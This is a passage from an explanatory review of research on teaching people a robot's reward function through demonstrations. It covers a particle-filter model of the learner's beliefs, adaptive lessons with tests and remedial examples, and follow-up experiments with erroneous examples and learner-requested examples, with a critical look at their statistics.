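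The number κ (kappa) controls how steeply the likelihood falls, and Lee set it to 2. A belief with μ·x = −0.5 therefore keeps e^(−1), or about 0.37, of its probability, and even the most contrary belief, with μ·x = −1, keeps about 0.14. The program then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one.

### A worked update

Suppose the cloud has only three particles, in which mud is as bad as one, three and five steps respectively. The true value is three. Recharging has a weight of zero in all three particles, to keep the arithmetic short.

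The robot first takes a two-step detour around the small patch. The difference in feature counts is (−1, 0, 2), which becomes (−0.45, 0, 0.89) when scaled. The one-step belief, also scaled, is (−0.71, 0, −0.71). Their dot product is −0.32, so this belief keeps e^(−0.63), or 53%, of its probability. The other two beliefs satisfy the constraint and keep all of their probability.

Next, the robot drives through the wider patch. The learner then takes a test on a similar map and wrongly predicts a four-step detour.

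| Event | Constraint | Mud = 1 step | Mud = 3 steps | Mud = 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Robot takes a two-step detour | Mud costs at least 2 steps | 21% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Robot drives through to save four steps | Mud costs at most 4 steps | 22% | 41% | 37% |
| Learner predicts a four-step detour | Learner thinks mud costs at least 4 steps | 10% | 44% | 46% |

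The filter handles the contradiction between the last two rows. The five-step belief becomes the most probable, as it should after that answer, but the correct belief remains only slightly less probable.

Repetition also has an effect in this model. Showing the small detour again, straight after the first time, would cut the one-step belief from 21% to 12%, whereas a repeat had no effect in the earlier model. The newer model is probably more realistic here, since people can miss the point of a run the first time.

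The five-step belief predicts the wrong path, but the wider patch hardly affects it because the directions for penalties of four and five steps are less than 3 degrees apart on the sphere. The directions for one and two steps are 18 degrees apart, so the filter penalizes someone who slightly underestimates the mud much more than someone who overestimates it by the same number of steps.

Beliefs about recharging also affect the result. If the one-step belief included the true value of recharging, 3.5 steps, it would keep 79% of its probability after the small detour instead of 53%, even though it would still predict the same wrong path. The likelihood measures how far a belief is from a boundary on the sphere, which is a convenient but sometimes poor proxy for how easily a person would notice the mistake.

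### Resampling and starting again

After many updates, a few particles can hold nearly all the probability, leaving the program with little detail about the beliefs that matter. It checks for this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. In the last row of the table, the three particles are equivalent to about 2.4 equally probable ones.

When this number falls too low, the program draws a new set of particles from the old one. Probable particles may appear several times in the new set, and improbable ones may disappear. The program also shifts the particles slightly at random so that the copies don't all sit in the same place. It adjusts the number of particles to how widely they are spread, since a tight cluster needs fewer.

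Resampling too often causes the opposite problem, because the cloud can become so concentrated that later answers can't move it. A robot faces a similar difficulty when someone carries it somewhere else, which makes its estimate of its position useless. Engineers call this the kidnapped robot problem, and Lee and colleagues borrowed a solution to it.

Suppose every particle is close to the robot's true weights, which means the program's estimate is that the learner has understood. The learner then chooses between two equally long routes and avoids the one with a recharging station. This suggests they think recharging is penalized, so every particle is far on the wrong side and keeps only about 23% of its probability. If the total remaining probability falls below a threshold, the program resets the filter by adding new particles, mostly on the side that fits the answer. The estimate can then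 shift more easily if the learner had the wrong idea all along.

### Twenty-five expectations

To choose a corrective demonstration or another test, the program predicts which paths the learner might expect. Many particles would lead to the same prediction, so the program uses only 25 and tries to spread them out.

The method first draws candidates from a copy of the cloud, favoring the probable ones. It then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already picked, until it has 25. This keeps the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen belief to at most twice the minimum possible with 25 choices. The chosen beliefs cover a wide range of expectations, but an unlikely belief at the edge of the cloud can count as much as a likely one in the middle.

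Planning paths for 25 new beliefs during a lesson would still be slow. Lee therefore computed the optimal policies for 2,500 beliefs in advance, and the program treats each particle as the nearest of these. If those beliefs were evenly spaced, they would be about 4 degrees apart, which is more than the distance between mud penalties of four and five steps in the example. The rounding could therefore change the path the program expects from a learner.

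### Other ways to model an approximate learner

Huang and colleagues also gave each candidate reward a probability, but they kept the same set of candidates throughout the lesson, so the model could never get closer to the true reward than the best initial candidate. They considered several ways people might reason approximately. In one type of model, each example multiplies a candidate's probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the path the robot took and the path the candidate predicts, and λ controls how much that distance matters.

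The distance can be a difference in reward or in physical position. Physical distance accounts for people who can't tell similar-looking paths apart, such as two paths where a car leaves slightly different amounts of room when passing another. Lee's filter doesn't account for this, because it uses only the beliefs on either side of a constraint, not how different the paths look.

Huang and colleagues tested these models by using each one to choose examples of a self-driving car's behavior. People predicted the car significantly better after seeing examples chosen with one of the approximate models than after seeing those chosen for an exact learner. The other approximate models did about as well as the exact one. People did best when the examples were chosen with an approximate model and also had to cover every driving strategy, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind it.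 These results support modeling people as approximate learners, but the kind of approximation matters.

### Learners who copy the robot

Every particle is a set of reward weights, so the filter can't represent a learner who doesn't think about rewards. Comments from the 2021 experiments suggest that such learners exist. One participant described the main effort as memorizing "the patterns of each level/stage" and matching the best moves to them. Another did reason about rewards, turning five delivery runs into five inequalities. Assuming that each step lost 1 point, this participant worked out that entering mud lost at least 3 and that a delivery was worth at least 20. The actual values were 3 and 26.

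The two coders who sorted such remarks gave the same label to 79% of them. In the first experiment, where people saw two or three runs per game, the coders classed 32% of the remarks as reward reasoning and 27% as imitation. In the second, where people saw five runs, the figures were 68% and 12%. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relates this to an earlier suggestion that people imitate more when a situation is unfamiliar.

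The evidence is limited. The first experiment produced 17 remarks and the second 30, all from only 27 of the 162 participants. Commenting was optional, and people who had worked out the scoring may have been more eager to comment. Of the 15 people who left more than one remark, the coders agreed that eight kept to one style and four changed, but they couldn't agree about the other three. A program that identified a learner's style at the start might therefore be wrong about it later.

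Copying is a reasonable strategy, and Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) modeled it in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, comparing learners who infer rewards with learners who imitate. Their imitation model draws on exemplar theory, the psychological theory that people classify new things by their similarity to things they remember. According to *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 results suggest that people learn more when the examples suit the approach they favor.

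The filter could easily be wrong about an imitator. An imitator who remembers the small detour might draw a detour around the wider patch because the maps look alike. The program would then raise the probability that this person overestimates the mud penalty and search for a run to correct that belief. But the person has no particular belief about the penalty and might learn more from seeing both maps side by side. Narayan later found that people who reasoned about rewards predicted the robot best, so the filter may be least accurate for the learners who most need help.

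### Wrong signs and wrong arithmetic

In the experiment that tested the filter as part of adaptive lessons, Lee also asked participants to guess the reward weights after each game. A rough first analysis checked only whether they knew which features raised the reward and which lowered it.

| Lesson | Delivery game: signs right | Delivery game: signs wrong | Skateboard game: signs right | Skateboard game: signs wrong |
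|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 34 | 32 | 36 | 30 |
| With tests and correct answers | 37 | 31 | 34 | 32 |
| Fully adaptive | 40 | 28 | 37 | 31 |

(Technical problems prevented the researchers from recording some guesses.)

Even after fully adaptive lessons, 28 of 68 people got the signs wrong in the delivery game. If a guess counted as right only when all three signs were right, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, so the participants had learned something. But many could not have described the reward even roughly. The differences between the three kinds of lesson are small enough to be due to chance.

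The question itself may have caused some of these mistakes. A person who thinks of mud as a 3-point penalty might write 3 instead of −3. In the skateboard game, every move lost 1 point, and riding the skateboard gave back 0.825. A participant who thought of riding as a penalty of 0.175 would predict every path correctly and still give the wrong sign. Lee had already changed this game's scoring because people seemed to struggle even more with the signs in an earlier version.

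The result from the delivery game is harder to explain away, because recharging does add points and mud does subtract them. Lee takes the result as a sign that people probably don't infer rewards the way the algorithm does. The result doesn't show that they failed to learn the robot's behavior. People with fully adaptive lessons had an average regret of 0.16 per test, equivalent to one needless mud crossing in every four tests. Lee doesn't report whether the 28 people with wrong signs made more of these mistakes than the others. If they didn't, the particles would be better understood as a summary of how people predict than as a record of what they think.

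The filter also assumes that learners plan perfectly, so that every wrong answer reflects a wrong belief. In a later experiment, people who were given the exact weights still made mistakes. Someone who knows that mud is as bad as three steps might miscount a four-step detour as two and predict that the robot will take it. The program would update the cloud as in the last row of the table, making the five-step belief the most probable. It would then try to correct the learner's belief about mud, which was already right, when the learner needed help with counting.

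### The same learning rate for everyone

κ acts as a learning rate. If it is 0, every likelihood is 1 and the learner learns nothing from any demonstration. After the small detour in the worked example, the one-step belief has a probability of 30% if κ is 0.5, 21% if it is 2, and 9% if it is 5. A program with the wrong κ could move on too early or keep repeating something the learner already knows.

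Lee chose 2 because it seemed to balance signal and noise well, and used it for every participant. Huang and colleagues chose their settings assuming that people would benefit from more than one or two examples. Lee suggests that future researchers could use past data to fit κ and the number of sampled beliefs to a population or an individual.

The filter also uses the same κ for demonstrations and answers. An answer is direct evidence of what a learner thinks, or at least of what they predict, while a demonstration might have made no impression. A lower κ for demonstrations than for answers might be more realistic. The update also has no term for forgetting, so a constraint from the first minute of the lesson counts as much as one from the last.

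Other researchers have begun to model differences between learners. *CANINE* (2026) describes a system that coaches visually impaired people to use a robot guide dog. Its learner model has a separate learning rate for each skill, and the researchers draw these rates from a distribution so that they vary between people. The model assumes that practice always improves a skill, but by less each time. That may suit physical skills, but it couldn't describe a learner who is set back by a confusing robot run.

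A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes choosing demonstrations by tracking probabilities over possible rewards, much as the particle filter does. It also mentions a personalized method that assigns probabilities to whole policies instead. Such a model might describe imitators better, since it doesn't require their answers to come from a reward.

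Nobody has yet shown how accurate Lee's filter is for individuals. Lee and colleagues found that complete adaptive lessons lowered regret, but they didn't report how often the filter predicted a learner's next answer. The lessons might have worked because of the extra practice and feedback, even if the belief model was poor. The experiment's data are public, so other researchers could replay each person's answers through the filter, try different values of κ, and compare its predictions with those of a model that copies the most similar demonstration.

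## Testing the learner and adapting the next lesson

A belief model can change a lesson only if the learner answers questions before the lesson is over. Lee and colleagues therefore designed lessons that pause after every few demonstrations to test the learner. The lesson moves on if the learner answers correctly, and otherwise gives more help with whatever they misunderstood.

### One lesson from start to finish

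The program divides the knowledge components into batches and teaches one batch per lesson. For the delivery robot, the first batch sets limits on the mud penalty, and the lesson could go like this:

1. The learner watches the robot take a two-step detour around a small patch and then drive through a wider patch to save four steps. Each run adds one new constraint.
2. In a diagnostic test, the learner traces the path they expect on a new map, where going around the mud would add four steps. They draw the detour.
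3. The program immediately shows them how their path differs from the robot's, which goes straight through.
4. A remedial demonstration teaches the missed constraint again, on a map with as little clutter as possible.
5. In a remedial test, the learner applies the same constraint on another new map.
6. If they get it wrong again, the demonstrations stop. The program gives them more tests, showing the correct path after each mistake, until they answer correctly.

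The program then starts the next batch. Someone who passes the diagnostic tests skips steps 3 to 6.

The program finds the missed constraint by comparing the feature counts of the learner's path with those of the robot's. Here, the learner has missed that the penalty for mud is at most that of four steps. The missed constraint may come from outside the batch. If the robot goes around a small patch of mud in six steps and the learner draws a dry route of eight, the two paths differ only in their number of steps. The learner has missed that steps are penalized, and another example about mud wouldn't address the mistake.

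Many maps can teach the same constraint. The program uses the belief model to predict what this learner would expect on each one, then picks the map that should teach or test the constraint best. It chooses from maps the designers defined in advance. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*, by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, notes that listing every possible map can take a lot of computation, and that a robot that moves continuously would first need its surroundings divided into discrete positions.

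One correct remedial answer counts as mastery of a constraint, which is a lenient standard. A learner guessing between two plausible routes has a 50% chance of passing the diagnostic test and a 75% chance of passing by the end of the remedial test. A stricter standard, such as two correct answers in a row, would catch more guessers but lengthen the lesson for everyone who needed help.

### Why the tests look unlike the demonstrations

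The program chooses test maps that differ as much as possible from the demonstrations and contain distracting objects, such as mud patches far from any sensible route. If the test map looked like the demonstration, a learner could pass the test by copying the robot's earlier path. Lee suspected that people in the earlier experiments had done well on hard tests by remembering similar runs.

The remedial demonstration, by contrast, uses a simple map so that a learner who has just made a mistake can more easily see which feature mattered.

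Difficult tests can also lead the program to demonstrate something the learner already knows. The program treats every wrong answer as a sign of a mistaken belief, even when the learner merely overlooked a shorter route on a crowded map.

### The testing effect

Lee and colleagues also use tests because answering questions can itself help people learn, which psychologists call the testing effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember from the other, without feedback.

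| Time until the final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after a practice test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment, some students studied a passage in four sessions, while others studied it in one session and then took three tests. A week later, the students who had only studied recalled 40% of the passage. Those who had taken tests recalled 61%, although they had read it an average of 3.4 times, compared with 14.2 for the other group. Before leaving the first session, the students who had only studied were more confident that they would remember the passage.

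These results fit adaptive robot lessons imperfectly. Testing worked better than rereading only after a delay, and rereading was better after five minutes. Lee's participants took their final tests right after each lesson, when the testing effect would be weakest or even reversed.

Tests can also help indirectly, through what happens afterwards, such as feedback or extra study of whatever the learner got wrong. *The Power of Testing Memory* (2006), a review by Roediger and Karpicke, distinguishes these effects from the direct effect of retrieving something from memory. The closed loop relies heavily on the indirect effects, which could help people immediately. The review describes a 1917 experiment in which children recited what they had read and could look back at the text when they got stuck. Reciting helped in almost all conditions, even on immediate tests. For prose, spending about 60%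 of the time on recitation worked best, so learners apparently still needed a fair amount of study.

Predicting a robot's path is also more like solving a problem than recalling a passage, and the evidence that testing helps people learn to solve problems from worked examples is mixed. Van Gog and Kester (2012), in *A test of the testing effect*, gave 40 students either worked examples only or examples alternating with similar problems to solve. The two groups did equally well after five minutes, but the examples-only group did better after a week. Van Gog, Kester and colleagues (2015), in *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance*, found no benefit from testing in four experiments.

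In a larger classroom experiment, reported in *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance than example study* (2025), 166 Dutch fifth-graders either studied worked examples or solved practice problems. The groups again did about equally well after five minutes, but this time those who had solved problems did better after a week, even on a fairly complex task.

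Carvalho, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger (2022), in *Learning depends on knowledge*, suggest that the best mix of examples and practice depends on what people are learning. They taught the areas of geometric shapes, either as formulas to remember or as calculations to carry out. Each learner saw one example followed by three practice questions, or alternated between examples and questions. Learners did better with mostly practice when remembering formulas, and with alternation when doing calculations. The researchers argue that examples help learners pick out what is relevant, while practice strengthens whatever they have picked out, relevant or not. A limit on the mud penalty is more like a calculation than a formula, because the learner has to apply it to a different map each time. This supports alternating demonstrations with tests, as the closed loop does, though the difference between formulas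 and calculations was only modestly significant (p = .038).

A learner who has practiced on some maps also has to cope with others. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) combined 122 experiments with 10,382 participants in total and found that testing can help people apply what they learned in new contexts, compared with seeing the material again.

### An experiment with three kinds of lesson

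Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and compared three kinds of lesson:

- The **open-loop** lesson consisted only of demonstrations, which the program had chosen in advance.
- The **feedback-only** lesson added a diagnostic test after each batch and showed the correct path after a mistake, but then moved on.
- The **full-loop** lesson also included remedial demonstrations and tests, and continued until the learner answered correctly.

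Everyone learned the delivery and skateboard games, in an order that varied between participants. After each lesson, they predicted the robot's path on six new maps. The researchers gave all three groups the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game. So the typical full-loop learner's lesson was no longer than the others', though a learner who kept making mistakes could have had a much longer one.

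The full-loop group began with 70 people. The researchers removed one who passed every diagnostic test and so never needed remedial help, and another they suspected of not paying attention, because that person failed so many similar tests. This left 68 people in each group. Only one of the original 70 passed every diagnostic test. The demonstrations contained all the necessary information, but almost everyone missed or misapplied some of it.

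The table shows average regret on the final tests, where lower is better.

| Lesson | Delivery game | Skateboard game | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.210 | 0.624 | 0.42 |
| Feedback only | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.160 | 0.328 | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the open loop, a significant difference (p = .027). The feedback-only group did not differ significantly from either, but its average regret was much closer to the full-loop group's, so simple tests and corrections may account for most of the improvement.

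Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, where the full loop cut regret by almost half (p = .014). In the easier delivery game, regret fell from the equivalent of two needless mud crossings in six tests to one and a half, but Lee and colleagues report no significant difference. The full-loop and feedback-only groups performed almost identically there, so the remedial lessons seem to have added nothing.

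Measured in points, the full loop's benefit was six times as large in the skateboard game as in the delivery game, partly because Lee scales each game's weights separately. A wasted step counts as 0.72 points in the skateboard game and 0.21 in the delivery game. Measured in wasted steps, the benefit was less than twice as large, with about 0.41 steps saved per test in the skateboard game and 0.24 in the delivery game.

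### How strong the evidence is

The lessons differed significantly only in regret, not in the share of optimal answers, and the researchers chose regret after trying both, according to the supplement. Regret is a sensible measure, and dividing it by the reward of the best path did not change which results were significant. But trying two measures gives two chances of finding a difference by luck. A simple correction for this doubles the p-value to .054, just above the usual threshold of .05.

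The groups may also have differed from the start. According to Lee, the researchers ran the full-loop lessons first because they had to match the other two lessons to the number of demonstrations and tests people received in the full loop. They therefore can't have randomly assigned people between the full loop and the other lessons. People who sign up for online studies on different days can differ in age, experience or motivation, although there is no particular reason to think they did here.

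Excluding the person who passed every diagnostic test probably made the full-loop group look worse, and excluding the person who kept failing probably made it look better. But an equally inattentive person in the open-loop group would have been harder to spot, because that lesson had no tests.

### People did not feel that they had learned more

Before the final tests, participants rated how well they understood the robot's strategy. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of lesson (p = .41). In the skateboard game, the open-loop group rated its understanding highest, averaging 3.6 out of 5, but made the worst predictions. The full-loop group averaged 3.3 and the feedback-only group 3.1. These differences may be due to chance, but the pattern resembles Roediger and Karpicke's finding that students who only reread a passage were the most confident and remembered the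 least. People who only watch demonstrations don't find out when they would have predicted the wrong path.

Participants also rated how frustrating, confusing and taxing the lessons were, and the researchers combined these ratings into a usability score from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

| Lesson | Delivery game | Skateboard game |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 3.53 | 3.21 |
| Feedback only | 3.49 | 2.64 |
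| Full loop | 3.69 | 2.82 |

The only significant difference between lessons was in the skateboard game, where people found the feedback-only lesson less usable than the open loop (p = .006). Several people in the feedback-only group asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

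Lee's thesis states in its summaries that people rated closed-loop teaching as more usable in one of the games, but its detailed results don't support this. The full loop's small advantage in the delivery game was not significant, and its average rating in the skateboard game was lower than the open loop's. One full-loop participant wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." This person also wanted more examples and practice, although the full loop already gave extra help after every mistake.

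The kind of lesson had no significant effect on how absorbed people felt or how much they thought each demonstration or test had improved their understanding. A designer who relied on these ratings could easily conclude that the open loop worked as well as the full loop.

### Which part of the loop helped

The experiment tests whether the full loop works as a whole. Unlike learners in the open loop, those in the full loop practice making predictions, see corrections, get extra examples after mistakes and stay with a batch until they answer correctly. The program also uses the belief model to choose the extra examples. Any of these differences could have lowered regret.

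One possible explanation is practice with the task. The final tests required people to trace paths on a grid, which the open-loop group had only watched the robot do. The other two groups had already traced paths and seen their mistakes, so they may have become better at counting steps and comparing routes without learning anything more about the robot's reward.

The rule that learners must answer correctly before moving on also means that quick learners finish early and struggling ones get more practice. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, but the full loop could give its weakest learners many more than the median. This might particularly reduce average regret, which depends heavily on the people who make the worst mistakes.

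Comparing the full-loop and feedback-only groups comes closer to isolating the belief model's effect, but the two groups' lessons also differ in their remedial examples and in when they move on. The groups' average regret differed by only about 0.04, and the belief model could explain at most part of that difference unless some other part of the full loop did harm. In remedial lessons, the program finds the missed constraint by comparing two paths, which requires no estimate of the learner's other beliefs. It needs the belief model only to choose among maps that teach or test that constraint.

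In theory, knowing what the learner believes can help a teacher. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) compares a teacher who sees the learner's current hypothesis at every step with one who knows only the initial hypothesis and chooses all the examples in advance. If the learner's responses were completely predictable, both teachers could give the same lesson. Watching the learner helps when people respond to the same example in different ways, as Lee's participants clearly did. But Lee's program has to infer the learner's hypothesis from a few drawn paths, so its choices may be far from those of the ideal adaptive teacher.

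### Separating the parts

Researchers could find out which parts matter by removing them one at a time. The following four lessons would all start with the same demonstrations and diagnostic tests, and all would show the correct path after every mistake.

| Lesson | What else the learner gets after a mistake | When the lesson moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | An example and a test for the missed constraint, chosen with the belief model | After a correct answer |
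| No belief model | An example and a test for the missed constraint, chosen only by how the maps look | After a correct answer |
| Random review | A random example and test from the same batch | After a correct answer |
| Matched review | Whatever a partner in the random-review group got at that point | When the partner's lesson moved on |

Comparing the full loop with the lesson that has no belief model would show whether tracking beliefs helps. Comparing the lesson without a belief model with random review would show how much it helps to address the learner's particular mistake. Random and matched review contain the same examples and tests, so any difference between them would come from letting the learner's own answers control the lesson. Educational researchers call this a yoked design. A fifth group could watch only demonstrations but practice tracing shortest paths on empty maps, which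 would show how much of any improvement comes from getting used to the task.

The researchers would also need to measure how long each lesson takes. Three of these lessons continue until the learner answers correctly, so better-chosen examples might help people finish sooner without improving their final predictions. An experiment that measured only regret could miss this benefit.

Such an experiment would need roughly 1,100 people per group if the true difference between full-loop and feedback-only lessons is the 0.04 that Lee and colleagues observed. With that many, researchers could detect it as clearly as the original study detected the difference between the full and open loops. They would need fewer people if they tested only the skateboard game, where the difference was about twice as large. Repeating the final tests a week later, when the testing effect should be strongest, would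 also show whether the practice helps people remember the robot's behavior.

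## Variants with wrong examples, learner requests and groups

In Lee's adaptive lessons, every demonstration shows the robot acting optimally, the program decides what the learner sees, and each learner works alone. Other researchers have tried showing people mistakes, letting them request examples, and teaching several people at once.

### Turning earlier mistakes into examples

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it. Narayan describes a study that used such "erroneous examples" to teach decimals in middle school. The researchers based the examples on known misconceptions, such as the belief that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. Pupils who corrected the errors did better on a delayed test than pupils who solved ordinary problems.

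To try this with a robot's reward, Narayan needed mistakes that people make. She reused the demonstrations and tests from Lee and colleagues' experiment, so she could look up how earlier participants had gone wrong on each map. If most of the wrong answers to a test were the same path, that path became the erroneous example. Otherwise, she grouped paths that earned the same reward and reflected the same misconception. On one delivery map, two wrong paths had the same number of steps and the same number of mud crossings. Both made sense only to someone who thought mud was less bad than two steps. Together they accounted for most of the wrong answers, so the more common one could represent both.

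This method finds the most common mistake among earlier learners, which the current learner may not make. Someone who overestimates the penalty for mud would probably gain little from correcting a path based on too low a penalty.

Narayan randomly assigned 39 people to three groups, which learned the delivery and skateboard games online. All three saw the same demonstrations, took tests on the same maps and saw the correct path after a wrong answer. The groups differed only in the format of the tests during the lesson.

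| Test format | What the learner does | First final test | Returned for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Draws the robot's path | 14 people | 12 people |
| Self-explanation | Draws the path and explains it in a text box | 13 people | 8 people |
| Erroneous example | Sees a wrong path, explains the error, then draws and explains the correct path | 12 people | 10 people |

A wrong example also gives the learner information about the right answer. Suppose a map has one small mud patch, and the learner sees that driving straight through is wrong. The only other sensible route is the two-step detour, so mud must be worse than two steps. The learner can then draw the right path without having already known this. That did no harm in Narayan's study, because she fixed the lessons in advance, but it would give an adaptive program less information about what the learner had believed.

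### No significant benefit

Everyone took a final test right after the lessons, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. Both tests involved only predictions. Narayan expected the group with erroneous examples to predict best, improve most between the tests, give the highest ratings of improved understanding and find the lessons most taxing. She expected the prediction-only group to be lowest on all four measures. The results supported none of her six hypotheses.

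| Difference between the three groups | p-value |
|---|---|
| Optimal answers, first and second test | .528 and .873 |
| Regret, first and second test | .695 and .927 |
| Change in optimal answers between tests | .590 |
| Change in regret between tests | .234 |
| Ratings of improved understanding | .252 |
| Ratings of how taxing the lesson was | .352 |

The thesis's abstract nevertheless suggests, based on changes between the two tests, that erroneous examples and self-explanation help people remember the robot's policy. The two groups that wrote explanations gave more optimal answers on the second test than on the first, while the prediction-only group gave fewer. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group and rose in the prediction-only group. But with p-values of .590 and .234, differences this large would often occur by chance. The self-explanation group had also lost the most people,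 with only eight of its 13 members returning.

The study is too small to show that the methods don't work. Narayan estimates that researchers would need at least 20 people per group to detect effects like those in earlier robot studies, and perhaps 40 to match the classroom research. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have skipped the thinking that was supposed to help them. In classrooms, erroneous examples tend to help pupils who already know more about the subject, and Narayan suggests that such examples might also suit people who are familiar with robots.

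### What the explanations reveal about reasoning

The two groups that had to explain themselves wrote 363 explanations. These are better evidence of how people reason than the optional remarks from Lee's earlier experiments, because everyone in the two groups had to write some. Two coders sorted the explanations into five categories and agreed on 78% of the 72 they both coded, with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

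Explanations about costs, rewards and tradeoffs were the most common. One learner wrote of a recharging detour that it would make the trip much longer and was "not worth it". Narayan then classified each of the 25 people by the kind of explanation they gave most often:

- Fifteen reasoned about rewards.
- Four restated the task, for example by saying that the robot had to drop off its package.
- Three mostly described how confident or confused they were.
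- Two imitated earlier examples.
- One fitted none of these categories.

The 15 who reasoned about rewards generally did better than the others on both final tests, measured by either optimal answers or regret. The exception was the one person in the last category, who did about as well or better. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning about rewards caused the better scores, although Narayan suggests that roboticists should encourage it. Understanding the robot may instead have produced the explanations, since people can explain that a detour isn't worthwhile only once they have worked that out. The category for the three people who mostly described their confidence or confusion partly reflects how well the lesson was going for them.

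More attentive participants may also have written better explanations and drawn better paths. Narayan raises the possibility that people who naturally reason about rewards are simply better at the task. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some learners to estimate what each feature is worth and others to look for the most similar run they have seen.

### Letting learners request examples

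People can also learn by choosing a situation and asking to see what the robot does there. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) combined such requests with examples chosen by a program called AI Teacher.

AI Teacher starts with a list of policies the learner might expect, each based on a different reward, and gives each a probability. After an example, it lowers the probability of the policies that would have led to a different action. It then searches several examples ahead by simulating many possible lessons, and picks the sequence that should most improve the learner's predictions. Between lessons of five actions each, learners can interrupt the sequence by placing the robot and other objects where they like, and the program shows them the robot's next action.

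Qian and Unhelkar tested three simulated robots. A rescue robot put out a fire, cleared debris, picked up a patient and visited a hospital, in that order, while avoiding a pond. A navigation robot went to the nearest odd-numbered door and avoided patches on the floor and even-numbered doors. A recycling robot picked items off a conveyor belt, preferring some kinds to others.

Each of the 24 participants, recruited at Rice University, learned about all three robots, with a different kind of lesson for each robot. A program chose all the examples in one lesson, the learner chose them all in another, and the learner could mix the two in the third. Every lesson had 25 examples, each showing one action. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives.

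The kind of lesson had no significant effect on people's predictions (p = .17) or their ranking of the objectives (p = .22), but it did affect how they rated the learning experience (p = .049). On average, people predicted all three robots better after mixed lessons than after lessons chosen entirely by a program. The gap was especially large for the recycling robot, at 90% compared with 68%. However, each figure comes from only eight people, because the 24 participants were divided among three kinds of lesson for each robot.

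The two lessons differed in how the program selected examples, as well as in whether learners could make requests. When the program chose every example, it used Huang and colleagues' method, whereas the mixed lessons used AI Teacher's. Some of the gap could therefore come from the selection method. Mixed lessons did about as well as lessons in which learners made all the requests, so there is no clear evidence that the program's choices added anything.

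### Who should choose the examples

A program already has the robot's reward, so it can set both limits on the delivery robot's mud penalty in two runs, one with the small patch and one with the wider patch. A learner who could request detours of any length up to 16 steps would have to search for the same limits, and might find them in three requests by trying eight steps, then four, then two.

That is only one extra run, so learners who search sensibly lose little. But they have to know what to ask, as with questions about a robot's plans. Someone who thinks the robot is counting all the mud on the map might keep adding patches far from its route and learn almost nothing.

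Learners have a better idea of what confuses them. AI Teacher's list had only 24 to 32 possible policies for each robot, and a person may expect behavior that isn't on it. Participants found the navigation robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that people didn't expect the navigation robot to drive backward. The policies on the list came from varying the weights in the robot's reward, so the list probably couldn't represent that misunderstanding. A learner could test the expectation right away by placing the robot with its back to a door.

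Participants liked having this control. In the survey, 92% rated their own requests as important to their learning, and three quarters wanted both kinds of example and the freedom to choose the mix.

Learners can also request situations that the designers left out. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) used AI Teacher with a real robot that sorted colored blocks into bins. One group of participants could request examples only in a simulation, while the other could also set up situations on the robot's table. Someone in the second group offered the robot a green pack of gum and green markers to see whether it would mistake them for green blocks, and another put a shoe on the table.

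People who had used the real robot and those who had used only the simulation both predicted ordinary situations almost perfectly. In unfamiliar situations, such as those with unexpected objects or changed lighting, the real-robot group scored 81% and the simulation-only group 75%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .20). The real-robot group also spent about 13.5 minutes learning, compared with 3.4 minutes for the simulation-only group, so any advantage might have come from the extra time.

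### Asking questions before choosing examples

A program can also question the learner and choose examples based on the answers. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) tested this more directly than Lee's comparison of complete lessons could. Its program picks quiz questions whose answers should best reveal which policy the learner expects, then chooses examples to correct that expectation.

The program also adjusts to how well each person seems to be learning. It starts by assuming a 50% chance that the learner will understand an example, then replaces this with the share of quiz questions they have answered correctly. If an example contradicts a policy, the program multiplies that policy's probability by the chance that the learner did not understand the example. The probability therefore falls by half if the chance of understanding is 50% and by three quarters if it is 75%. Lee's particle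 filter used the same learning rate for everyone.

In the experiment, 30 students first learned how a rescue robot and a navigation robot behaved, then had to learn each robot's new behavior after a supposed software update. All the students answered quiz questions during the second lesson without being told whether they were right, but the program used the answers to choose examples for only half of them.

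| Score on ranking the robot's objectives | Examples not based on answers | Examples based on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation robot | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Rescue robot | 76.9% | 88.5% |

Since both groups took quizzes, practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This is encouraging evidence that a program can use people's answers to choose better examples. Qian and colleagues call the improvement significant but don't report a p-value, and each group had only 15 people. The percentages fit 13 people per group more easily than 15, so the analysis may have left out some participants.

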